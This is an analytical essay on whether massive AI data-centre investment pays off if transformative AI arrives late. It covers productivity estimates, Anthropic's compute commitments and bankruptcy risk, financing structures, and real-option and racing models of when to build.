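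### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. His estimate is a useful check because it is based on the tasks AI can do rather than on companies' spending. Wachter and Wachter describe their own 5% gain without another breakthrough as roughly ten times larger than such estimates.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because GDP also rises when companies install more equipment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of less than 2% over ten years. In the Wachters' model, a 2% gain would mean an AI sector about 1.65 times its original size. That growth would justify companies spending about $1.3 trillion from 2024 through 2027, a little over half of the actual and planned total.

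Even this is generous to the companies, because the model assumes they collect the whole gain. If competition passes much of it on to customers as lower prices, a 2% rise in GDP would justify less investment. On the other hand, Acemoglu's estimate may be too low, because he made it in 2024 and AI can now do many more tasks. But Wachter and Wachter still find a large gap between their results and those of task-based studies that use newer data, so the age of his estimate does not fully explain the disagreement.

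### GATE and the case for spending far more

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) points to the opposite conclusion. In this model of the world economy, investment buys computing power and research, which let AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses the investment that gives households the most valuable consumption over time. Potlogea and Ho report that the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 65 times what the five hyperscalers spent that year.

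The planner spends heavily long before the money comes back because full automation could replace work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing it forward even slightly is worth a great deal. In the Wachters' model, jumps come at random however much companies spend, so spending early has no benefit. The two models differ mostly in whether building more computing capacity shortens the wait.

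To make the result more realistic, Potlogea and Ho first assumed that developers keep only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, and the investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. They are unsure why this is still so far above actual spending, and they consider the model's prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

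GATE has two more specific weaknesses for an investor facing a ten-year delay. According to the technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), the planner may doubt that full automation is possible, but in the simulation it always is, so a permanent plateau can exist only in the planner's beliefs. The model also has no competing companies, prices or interest rates, so it cannot show whether a company would get its money back, and investment that is excellent for households could still ruin the companies that make it.

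A later model, in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), suggests that the best timing of investment depends on how AI raises output. If AI mainly speeds up research, the best share of output to invest in AI starts high and falls as new ideas become harder to find. If AI mainly automates work, the share rises over time because the benefits of automation build up slowly. With both effects, the share first falls and then rises. On the slow-adoption path, this would favour spending on research early and leaving much of the equipment spending until later, when the economy can use the equipment.

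## Buying computing power too early: commitments, debt and ruin

An AI lab has to order computing power well before it knows how much it will sell. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, by Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports that Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. The lab then pays for that capacity for years, while most of its customers pay only for what they use and can leave at short notice. The lab still owes those payments if revenue comes later than expected, so it can go bankrupt even if it correctly predicted how large the AI market would become.

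### Amodei's arithmetic

Dario Amodei illustrated the danger in his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic began the year with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, after growing tenfold a year. At that pace, its annualized revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To serve that demand, the company would have to order $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

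If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $10 billion × 5 × 5 = $250 billion. The lab would then lose $750 billion a year before paying staff. Amodei thinks that even with $800 billion of revenue, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The shortfall in that case would be $200 billion a year, more than the $141 billion that, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised in total by October 2026.

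The table extends the example. The lab starts paying $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and its revenue grows smoothly. The last column shows the total losses until annual revenue reaches that amount.

| Revenue | Yearly rate at end of 2027, $ billions | Reaches $1 trillion | Total shortfall, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year, as planned | 1,000 | End of 2027 | 0 |
| Grows fivefold a year | 250 | November 2028 | 395 |
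| Grows tenfold a year, but starts a year late | 100 | End of 2028 | 609 |
| Grows fivefold a year to 2027, then doubles each year | 250 | End of 2029 | 918 |
| Grows fivefold a year to 2027, then stalls | 250 | Never | 3,750 over five years |

In the second row, demand is less than 11 months late, and the lab still needs almost $400 billion from someone else to survive. In general, if the yearly bill is C, revenue grows g-fold a year and demand arrives d years late, the shortfall is

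C × [d – (1 – g^(–d)) / ln g]

The first term in the brackets is the bill during the wait, and the second is the revenue earned in that time. A one-year delay costs 61% of a year's bill if revenue grows tenfold a year and 39% if it grows threefold. Faster growth makes the delay more expensive because the company was earning much less a year earlier.

Ordering too little computing power is a much smaller mistake than ordering too much. When Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, expensive short-term contracts cut into its profit margin, but it was never in danger of failing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he thinks revenue has about a 90% chance of exceeding it. The company also relies on its profit margin, because a lab that spends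 60 cents on computing per dollar of expected revenue can absorb a much larger revenue shortfall than one that spends 95 cents.

### Uncertainty about technology and about adoption

Amodei gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch is that it will take only one to three. He is less sure how soon customers will pay for it. He thinks trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubts it would take that long.

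His examples are ordinary business delays. A large company has to put a new tool through legal and security reviews, and employees may have to rewrite old software before it works with the AI. A new drug needs factories and regulators' approval, however quickly an AI discovers it. A five-year lag would be a shorter version of the slow-adoption path, and it would ruin a lab that had ordered its computing power to arrive when the technology was ready.

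Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real country of geniuses. If existing companies were slow to hire the AIs, he argued, the AIs could start their own companies or work on AI research. He thought Amodei's views were compatible with expecting AI to take ten years to produce trillions of dollars of value.

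Amodei replied that this is not his view, since he expects trillions of dollars of revenue by 2030. He also doubted that a lab would gain much by spending $1 trillion a year on computing rather than $300 billion, because returns diminish. Patel answered that the lab would gain much if a competitor were spending the trillion, and Amodei responded that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Amodei's position is consistent. A company that thinks early demand is very likely may still refuse a purchase that would destroy it if that demand didn't come, so we can infer little about its timeline from its orders. But Patel's observation is reassuring for anyone who expects a ten-year delay. Amodei estimates about a 10% chance of a delay beyond 2036, similar to the poor-growth case he plans for. The two cases differ, because revenue could grow well for years without transformative AI, or stall even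 if it were close.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. By 10 November 2026, its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. News reports in the preceding weeks gave very different totals.

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports the lowest figure, which came from a confidential draft of the prospectus seen by Reuters. Two Fortune articles on the public version, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), reached different figures on the same day. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) used the first amended version, which finally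 gave an official total.

| Total, $ billions | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | KSL | Planned spending with six partners over a decade |
| 542–567 | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of Google's chips for 2028–2031 |
| 630 | Tully | Seven agreements for computing services and equipment leases |
| Up to 750 | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
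| About 800 | Mowshowitz | A rounded total from the first public filing |
| 895.4 | Sean | All purchase and lease obligations, 2 November |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | The same obligations, 10 November |

Global Data Center Hub explains why reporters disagreed about the total. The first public filing left it blank and gave several measures that partly overlap: $265.6 billion of minimum purchases, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and about $245 billion of obligations Anthropic added after June. Kahn's $750 billion seems to be the sum of $475 billion of cloud purchases, $125.2 billion of five-year chip leases, and the top of the range for Google's later chips. The official totals leave out those later chips, which would bring Anthropic's plans to more than $1 trillion.

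Anthropic must pay most of this money even if it doesn't need the capacity. Tully found that $441 billion of the $630 billion, or 70%, was non-cancellable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions or comes with termination rights. The remaining $682 billion is 76% of the total.

Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud providers are among the firmest. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to provide.

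Other contracts commit the buyer to much less than their size suggests. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to less than $4 billion at any time. The same clause lets SpaceX end the deal if another customer offers more for the computing power.

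### How long Anthropic could wait

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes reports that a total of $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027. Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less. Kahn puts its contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, or 1.2 cents for each dollar of its current obligations. The company has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year minimums.

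Against this, Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its November stock-market listing added $79 billion, for a total of roughly $210 billion, not counting a private share sale it closed at the same time.

If Anthropic signed no more contracts, its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, and salaries and other costs stayed at about $20 billion, it would lose about $23 billion in the first year and $69 billion a year after that. Its cash would run out around the middle of 2030. To break even from late 2027, it would need revenue of about $137 billion a year, twice the current rate. That is a modest requirement for a company whose revenue grew about twelvefold in the past year.

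The main danger is that Anthropic keeps ordering computing power in proportion to its growth. Its yearly payments from late 2027 average about 1.7 times its current revenue. If its revenue reached $200 billion in 2028 and it had again committed to yearly payments of 1.7 times that amount, it would owe almost $350 billion a year. If revenue then stalled, it would lose about $145 billion a year before paying salaries. Anthropic could survive several years of flat revenue starting now, but it might not if the stall began two years later.

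OpenAI is not publicly traded, so it does not have to publish a schedule like Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing through 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. The two figures cover different periods, and it is unclear from either how much OpenAI could cancel. Even $120 billion a year is about three times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, and the company already spends about twice what it earns.

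### Who bears the loss

A late payoff hurts different people depending on how the company raised the money. In the table, "private credit" means loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market.

| Source of money | Who loses first | What late revenue does |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from other businesses | The company's shareholders | Lowers profits, but cannot force a default |
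| New shares | New and existing shareholders | Lowers the share price; the company has nothing to repay |
| Bonds | Shareholders, then bondholders | The company must pay from all its businesses |
| Leases | The tenant, then the landlord and its lenders | The tenant owes rent on idle capacity |
| Private credit | The borrower's owners, then the fund's investors | The borrower pays, renegotiates or defaults |
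| Loans secured on chips | The chips' owner, then junior lenders, then any guarantor | Lenders can seize chips that may have lost much of their value |

Selling shares is the best way to fund a long wait because shares have no repayment date. Anthropic's new shareholders could wait until 2040 for a profit. A borrower owes interest every few months and often has to repay or replace the loan within a few years. Replacing it is hardest when lenders have lost faith in AI.

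Leases can make a lab look less indebted than it is. Landlords, chip owners and cloud companies buy most of the equipment that Anthropic uses, and they can borrow to do so because Anthropic has promised to pay them. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a store chain signing a long lease before a mall is built so that the developer can borrow against the lease.

In Anthropic's largest chip-backed deal, several companies share any loss. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to own these assets) to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists two layers of senior notes, $6 billion and $25 billion, which the vehicle repays first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes, which absorb the first losses. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according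 to Cape Fear Advisors. Forkast puts the total for such deals at $71 billion, which probably includes a planned second deal of about $36 billion.

Suppose the debt covered the full price of the chips, at 8% interest over five years, and Anthropic stopped paying after a year. The vehicle would still owe about $29.4 billion. If the chips had lost 25% of their value, they would be worth $26.6 billion, and the junior lenders could absorb the difference. If the chips had lost 48%, the debt would exceed their value by $11 billion, so the junior lenders would lose nearly $4 billion and Broadcom would have to cover about $7 billion.

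The larger loss is also the more realistic one. If Anthropic stopped paying, the most likely reason would be a collapse in demand for AI, and few other labs would then want the chips. Broadcom would have to pay out on its guarantee while losing chip orders. According to Forlini, Broadcom has offered Anthropic up to $42 billion of financing, and Google and Amazon have offered another $35 billion between them.

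### Debt that outlasts the chips

A lender is safe as long as the chips are worth more than the remaining debt. The next table compares the value of $100 of chips, which falls 25% each year, with the remaining debt under three ways of borrowing the whole $100 at 8%.

| Years after purchase | Value of chips | Debt on a five-year loan with level payments | Debt on a ten-year loan with level payments | Debt on a ten-year bond repaid at the end |
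|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | $83 | $93 | $100 |
| 2 | $56 | $65 | $86 | $100 |
| 3 | $42 | $45 | $78 | $100 |
| 4 | $32 | $23 | $69 | $100 |
| 5 | $24 | $0 | $60 | $100 |

Even with the five-year loan, the debt exceeds the chips' value for three years. With a 20% down payment, the chips would be worth at least as much as the debt throughout that loan. No reasonable down payment makes the ten-year loan safe. A lender that finances chips for that long is relying on the borrower's other income.

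Hyperscalers have such income, so a ten-year Alphabet bond can be safe even though the chips it paid for will be worthless by the time it matures. But Alphabet will have to buy new chips while it is still paying for the old ones. During a ten-year delay, the company could owe money on two generations of equipment while earning revenue from only one.

Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year, compared with five years for its equipment leases with Broadcom. Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and must also cover fuel costs, which are not capped. A 20-year contract would still be running if the transformation came in 2037, when power might be very valuable, but Anthropic has to be able to pay for the decade before that.

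### Bonds, cash flow and the Bank of England

The four largest hyperscalers' free cash flow has fallen to $62 billion a year, so they are borrowing more to pay for their data centres. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is more than a third of the roughly $800 billion that the five hyperscalers are investing this year.

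Hyperscalers can easily afford to borrow $300 billion for one year's spending, since at 5% interest those bonds cost $15 billion a year. Ten years of borrowing at that pace would leave them owing $3 trillion and paying $150 billion a year in interest, more than twice their latest free cash flow. They can stop well before that, because most of their spending is optional. If the four largest firms cut their yearly capex by $300 billion, they would still be investing over $400 billion a year, and their free cash flow would rise to about $360 billion. They have less freedom to cut spending they have already committed to in contracts. Sean puts Amazon's leases that are signed but have not yet started at $165 billion.

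In its Financial Stability Report that month, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread. It also said share prices looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic shows the circularity. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, has offered it financing, rents computing to it and buys its models. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the orders that Amazon's cloud division has yet to fulfil. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could lose money on its shares, its financing and its data centres at once. Amazon could absorb those losses, but a pension fund that owned Amazon shares, chip-backed notes and a stake in a private credit fund might discover that all three could lose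 money for the same reason.

The Bank warns about how losses would spread but does not forecast that AI revenue will disappoint. Its warning applies most strongly to the plateau path, where many borrowers would run into trouble together. If adoption is merely slow, weak borrowers would fail one at a time and stronger companies could buy their equipment.

### Which firms could survive a ten-year delay

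The table gives a judgment for each type of firm, assuming the firm keeps ordering at roughly its current pace until the delay becomes obvious.

| Firm | Steady growth | Slow adoption | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft | Survive | Survive with low returns | Survive with large losses |
| Meta | Survives | Survives if it cuts spending | Survives with large losses |
| Oracle | Survives | Depends on OpenAI | In danger |
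| Anthropic | Survives | Probably survives | In danger |
| OpenAI | Survives if investors keep funding it | In danger | Probably needs a rescue |
| Neoclouds with heavy debt | Survive if they have long contracts | Many in danger | Most fail |
| Chip makers | Survive | Survive | Survive with much lower sales |

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have the best protection because they earn money from many other products and can stop building. Meta has profitable advertising but no cloud business through which to rent out idle computing power. It could still look for a few large customers, and Forkast reports that Anthropic has held preliminary talks with Meta.

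Oracle is the most exposed hyperscaler because its capex is very large for its size and OpenAI is a major customer. The new contracts in which customers pay in advance or bring their own chips reduce the risk. But if OpenAI could not pay for the capacity Oracle has already built, Oracle would have to find another tenant, and on the plateau path other providers would be looking for tenants too.

On the plateau path, the labs would want to save money by training fewer models, but non-cancellable contracts would delay those savings. Anthropic would still owe its minimums to Google and Microsoft until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, so the labs' spending on research computing would fall more slowly than their need for it. This protects data-centre owners only while the labs can pay. If a lab were about to fail, its suppliers might do better to accept lower payments, or shares in the lab, than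 to insist on the full amount.

OpenAI has less room for error than Anthropic because it depends on investors even while its revenue is growing quickly. Slow adoption would be especially hard on it. Even if its models were extremely capable, its investors would have to decide every year or two whether to keep funding it. Some might prefer to sell the company to a hyperscaler that could afford to wait.

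Most neoclouds have neither large businesses outside computing nor Anthropic's cash. A neocloud that rents its chips to Microsoft for six years and repays its loans in five could survive any of the three delays. One with a two-year contract with an unprofitable lab could fail even on the steady-growth path, if the lab moved to newer chips when the contract ended.

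## Reasons to build early, to wait or to build in stages

A company that could survive a ten-year delay still has to decide how much to build now. The usual rule, to invest whenever the net present value (NPV) is positive, compares building now with never building and leaves out the option of building later, which most companies have.

### The value of waiting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% discount rate, the expected sales are worth $1,100, so building now has an NPV of $300. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, and the factory will then be worth $1,650. The NPV of waiting is

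0.5 × (1,650 – 800) / 1.10 = $386

Waiting is better by $86, even though the firm gives up a year of sales, because the firm can avoid building a factory that would lose money. Economists call the right to invest later a real option, by comparison with an option to buy shares. A firm that builds now gives up that option, so the factory must be worth more than its $800 cost plus the $386 option. In this example, the firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642.

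Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gave the general principle that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the resulting information is worth. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derived a formula for the value of the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the approach into a book-length theory of investment.

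Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, reports that in many calculations of irreversible investment under uncertainty, a project should go ahead only when it is worth at least double its direct cost. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that knew its future demand would build 1.5 units of capacity, but it should build only 0.67 units if demand typically varies by 20% a year.

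These examples assume that equipment lasts forever. A chip loses value quickly, so a company that buys too many is stuck with them for only a few years. Suppose the widget factory's output shrank by 25% a year and the owner could top it up each year. If the factory cost $229, the same fraction of the value of its expected sales as before, building now would be about $3 better than waiting. For a building that costs $571 and loses 4% a year, waiting would be $51 better. Uncertainty about demand is therefore a stronger argument against a 20-year lease than against a chip, unless the company can find another use for the building.

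Technical progress is a separate reason to delay buying chips. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a small pilot or wait. A system installed today captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements. If the company learns nothing from running it, faster expected progress favours waiting whenever

probability that adopting later will be profitable > ρ

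The same reasoning applies to data centres. A chip bought in 2026 benefits from later improvements in software but not in chips, so if software accounts for half of future progress, ρ is 50%. At that value, a company that is 80% sure it will want computing later has more reason to wait if it expects progress to speed up. But Tewari's model leaves out competitors, and Pindyck acknowledges that a firm may be unable to wait if a rival could take the market first.

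### A larger share of a late prize

In *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, an article for the asset manager T. Rowe Price, Eiswert (2026) argues that spending can continue despite doubts about near-term returns, partly because of "the option value of staying in the race". In this view, building early preserves a company's option to compete later, which it may lose if it drops out.

In an invented example, a firm that builds now loses 30 in present value on current AI models but raises its share of a prize of 1,000 in year ten from 5% to 15%. The extra 100 is worth about 46 today at a discount rate of 8% and about 25 at 15%, so building now gains 16 at the lower rate and loses 5 at the higher one. It breaks even at about 12.8%, where 100 / 1.128^10 equals 30.

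The result also depends on when the prize arrives and how long the lead lasts. In the columns marked "fading lead", the firm's extra share shrinks by 10% a year.

| Year the prize arrives | 8%, lasting lead | 8%, fading lead | 15%, lasting lead | 15%, fading lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +49 | +28 | +36 | +18 |
| 5 | +38 | +10 | +20 | –1 |
| 10 | +16 | –14 | –5 | –21 |
| 15 | +2 | –24 | –18 | –27 |
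| 20 | –9 | –27 | –24 | –29 |

A lead that fades slowly is enough to justify building early for a prize in year three, but not for one in year ten. Even at the 8% rate, a ten-year wait is worthwhile only if the extra share shrinks by less than about 4% a year.

The result is similar if the arrival date is uncertain. If the prize has a 10% chance of arriving each year, starting now, a lasting lead is worth 56 at the 8% discount rate. If that chance begins only after ten years, the lead is worth 26, less than the 30 it costs.

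The firm may also be able to catch up later. Suppose it could still gain the extra share in year five at a loss of 50, which is 34 in today's money at 8%. By then it would know whether the prize was coming at all. If p is the probability that the prize is real, the two choices are worth

Build now: 46p – 30

Wait until year five: p × (46 – 34)

Building now is better only if p is above about 88%. If the firm could never catch up, the threshold falls to about 65%. The case for building early therefore depends heavily on whether the firm could buy the same position later.

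### Which advantages would last ten years

Having the best model is a short-lived advantage. Zhang and colleagues simulate two labs deciding when to release new models. In the simulation, the lead changes two or three times a year if a release costs 4–6% of the leading labs' yearly revenue, and eight to 12 times if it costs less than 1%. Earlier computing may have helped a lab take the lead, but the lab needs new computing to keep it.

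Business customers are more likely to stay than ordinary users. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that companies can use low early prices to build their AI products into customers' operations. The cost of switching may then keep those customers even after better alternatives appear. Ordinary users quickly move to the newest best model, according to the consultancy KPMG. A cloud company that manages a customer's records and permissions could plausibly keep some of its advantage for ten years, but a chatbot company probably could not.

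Skills and data give a company some reason to build early. Engineers who have run large clusters are valuable, but they can change employers, and their knowledge of 2026 hardware will be outdated by 2036. A company can keep its skills current by building steadily, without building as much as possible at the start. Data on how customers use a product helps improve it, but rivals collect data from their own customers too.

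Power is the most durable of these advantages, and KPMG reports that some data-centre operators have signed nuclear power contracts lasting two decades. But a company that won't need power until 2037 can wait several years before applying for a grid connection, provided the queues don't get much longer.

Supply contracts mostly give buyers priority for deliveries over the next few years. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, over four times its planned capex for the year. Such contracts can keep rivals short of capacity in the late 2020s, but the chips delivered under them will be nearly worthless by 2036.

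Microsoft's pause in expanding its data centres illustrates the trade-off in waiting to build. In eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said the pause had let Oracle catch up with Microsoft and even overtake it in projected capacity. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company had not wanted to become a low-margin host for one customer, OpenAI, or to be stuck with old hardware.

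Microsoft stayed in the market despite the pause. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48% in the third quarter of 2026, Chittum reports. Microsoft could not meet all the demand, so it probably lost some sales. But Oracle took on more of the risk that OpenAI will be unable to pay.

### Building because rivals build

KPMG describes the hyperscalers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company fears that spending too little will give a rival a permanent lead in AGI. A simple contest illustrates the problem. Suppose n firms compete for a prize worth V today and divide it in proportion to their spending. If each firm chooses the amount that is best for itself, given what the others spend, each will spend

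V × (n – 1) / n²

A prize of 1,000 in year ten has a present value V of 463 at an 8% discount rate. If five firms compete for it, each spends 74, receives 93 and gains 19. If all five halved their spending, they would keep the same shares and gain 56 each. But if only one firm halved its spending, its share would fall from 20% to 11% and its gain would fall to 14, so no firm has a reason to cut alone.

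A ten-year delay should weaken such a race. If the prize were available today, each firm in this example would spend 160, more than twice as much as with the delay. At a discount rate of 15%, a prize in year ten would justify spending only 40 per firm.

Economists studied similar races long before the AI boom. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can produce more innovation than is best for society, and that companies may do research too fast while taking too few risks. Critics make a similar complaint about AI labs, that they concentrate too much on scaling up language models. Some duplication is still useful because several attempts at an uncertain problem are more likely to succeed than one, but competition can lead to too many attempts, as *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*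 points out.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates this effect for AI. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The figure rises to about three times if customers buy little more when prices fall. If the lower estimate applied to the roughly $800 billion that the hyperscalers are investing in 2026, the best amount for society would be about $530 billion.

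The model assumes that companies are in a contest, so it can estimate how much a race would add to spending but not whether a race is the main cause. The BIS is also concerned about the companies' combined returns. Its economists found that the sector's total payoff, after investment costs, could turn negative in adverse scenarios, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*.

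In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn argues that the dispute over AI spending is about speed, not how much AI will eventually matter. He imagines one company that controls all AI and knows that AI will be as transformational as the internet. That company would take its time, waiting for some revenue, seeing how liquid cooling worked in practice and choosing good places for new power plants. It would avoid committing to several years of construction at once, because new models and chips might need different buildings.

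Cahn adds that people who expect very fast progress in AI should worry more about data centres becoming outdated. His argument is persuasive if the payoff comes late, since a company gains little from owning the first version of a building it will need in 2037. But a company with no competitors might also build more slowly than is best for customers, because it could keep prices high by limiting supply.

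Overbuilding can also keep competitors out. Cahn suggests overbuilding may be rational for the largest cloud companies, because only firms that can absorb large write-offs can then afford to compete. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that a monopolist may do research early to block potential rivals. The strategy can fail if several large companies try it against one another, as British railways did in the 1840s.

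### Demand as the simpler explanation

The companies say they are building because demand exceeds what they can supply. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity was coming now and Amazon could fund its plan.

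This explanation may be enough for equipment that customers will use to capacity as soon as it is ready. If the rent covers the cost of the chips within a few years, a company can justify buying them without a race or transformative AI, and a monopolist would buy many of them too.

But some of the demand comes from labs racing one another. They use much of their computing for research and training to keep up, so the hyperscalers would have fewer orders if all the labs slowed down. Current demand also explains this year's purchases better than it explains a commitment that begins in 2030.

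Spending to protect an existing business can be rational and still leave shareholders worse off. Wang and Chen warn that such spending may help a cloud company keep its customers but destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return. Suppose a company would lose 40 units of existing profit by not building and 30 units by building. It should build, but its shareholders will still be 30 units worse off than if no company had started building.

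### Power first, chips later

A company can reduce its risk by committing first to the things that take longest to get and keep their value longest. The $40 billion site in the earlier example has $8 billion of buildings and power systems and $32 billion of computing equipment. Leaving only the buildings and power systems unused for three years costs about $2.4 billion in present value at an 8% discount rate. Leaving the whole site unused for that long costs about $23.7 billion, because the chips lose most of their value.

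Once the building is ready, the company should install chips if it is confident enough that customers will use them. At an 8% return, the equipment must earn about $10.6 billion in its first year to cover its user cost. If busy chips would earn $14 billion above running costs and idle ones nothing, the chance of demand must be at least 75%. A company with a signed customer can easily meet that standard, unlike one that is only hoping for a breakthrough.

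Microsoft built its Arizona site in stages. SemiAnalysis reports that the company completed a building of H100 chips in 2023, added a second building with newer H200s in 2024, and opened two more with still newer GB200s in 2025. The four buildings held about 130,000 chips. If Microsoft had bought all of them in 2023, it would have missed two rounds of improvement. Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast that new chips can need very different power and cooling, so a company should keep "scaling in time" instead of building everything at once to a single specification.

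The same reason limits the value of building shells early. Land and a grid connection are safer early purchases than a complete cooling system.

Meta has chosen to build early. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company should "aggressively front-load building capacity" in case superintelligence came sooner than expected. According to Gizmodo, he described the worst case as having to slow construction for a while until Meta needed what it had already built. That understates the cost if the early capacity includes chips, which lose value whether or not Meta needs them yet.

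Leases can delay part of the commitment. Fitzgerald reports that Meta is paying for 20% of two data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its share is about $8 billion, and it will start leasing the sites in 2028 and 2029. But a signed lease is a promise to pay even before it starts. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as the 2031 financial year.

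A short lease or an exit clause lets the tenant leave sooner, but the landlord and its lenders then bear the risk of an empty building. The BIS says that hyperscalers often lease data centres under long contracts with exit clauses, and that companies typically disclose little about the terms. An exit clause mostly changes who bears the loss. It reduces the industry's total loss only if the landlord can find another tenant or avoid buying more equipment.

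Cancellable orders work in a similar way. *Mark Zuckerberg Just Revealed Meta's "Break In Case of Emergency" AI Plan* (Phillips, 2026) presents SpaceX's cancellable deal with Anthropic as a template for Meta. Such flexibility may be expensive. At the low end of SpaceX's prices, a gigawatt costs $25 billion a year, twice the more usual rent of $12.5 billion, so a customer would pay as much for two and a half years as for five at the usual rent. Part of that premium is for getting the capacity immediately, not for the right to cancel. A lab that expects to need the capacity for only a year might still do better with the cancellable contract.

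A site with several possible uses is safer than one built for a single AI product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent spare computing to outside customers, which Fortune (2026) calls an "escape hatch". Meta is considering this too, and in its second-quarter call, Meta (2026) listed selling computing directly among its opportunities, alongside model access and AI agents for businesses. New Project Media reports that Meta could also use the capacity to improve its advertising and recommendations. Zuckerberg expects higher margins from selling AI products than from renting out computing.

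Outside companies ask Meta for computing or access to its models almost every week, according to Your AI Reference (2026), and Zuckerberg said the option of selling spare capacity gave him some of the confidence to build. Selling capacity protects Meta well if its own products fail while demand for AI stays strong. But on the plateau path, other companies would also be trying to rent out spare chips, so rents would fall when Meta needed the income. Using the chips for advertising is better protection against an industry-wide slump, but Meta may not have enough useful work for all of them.

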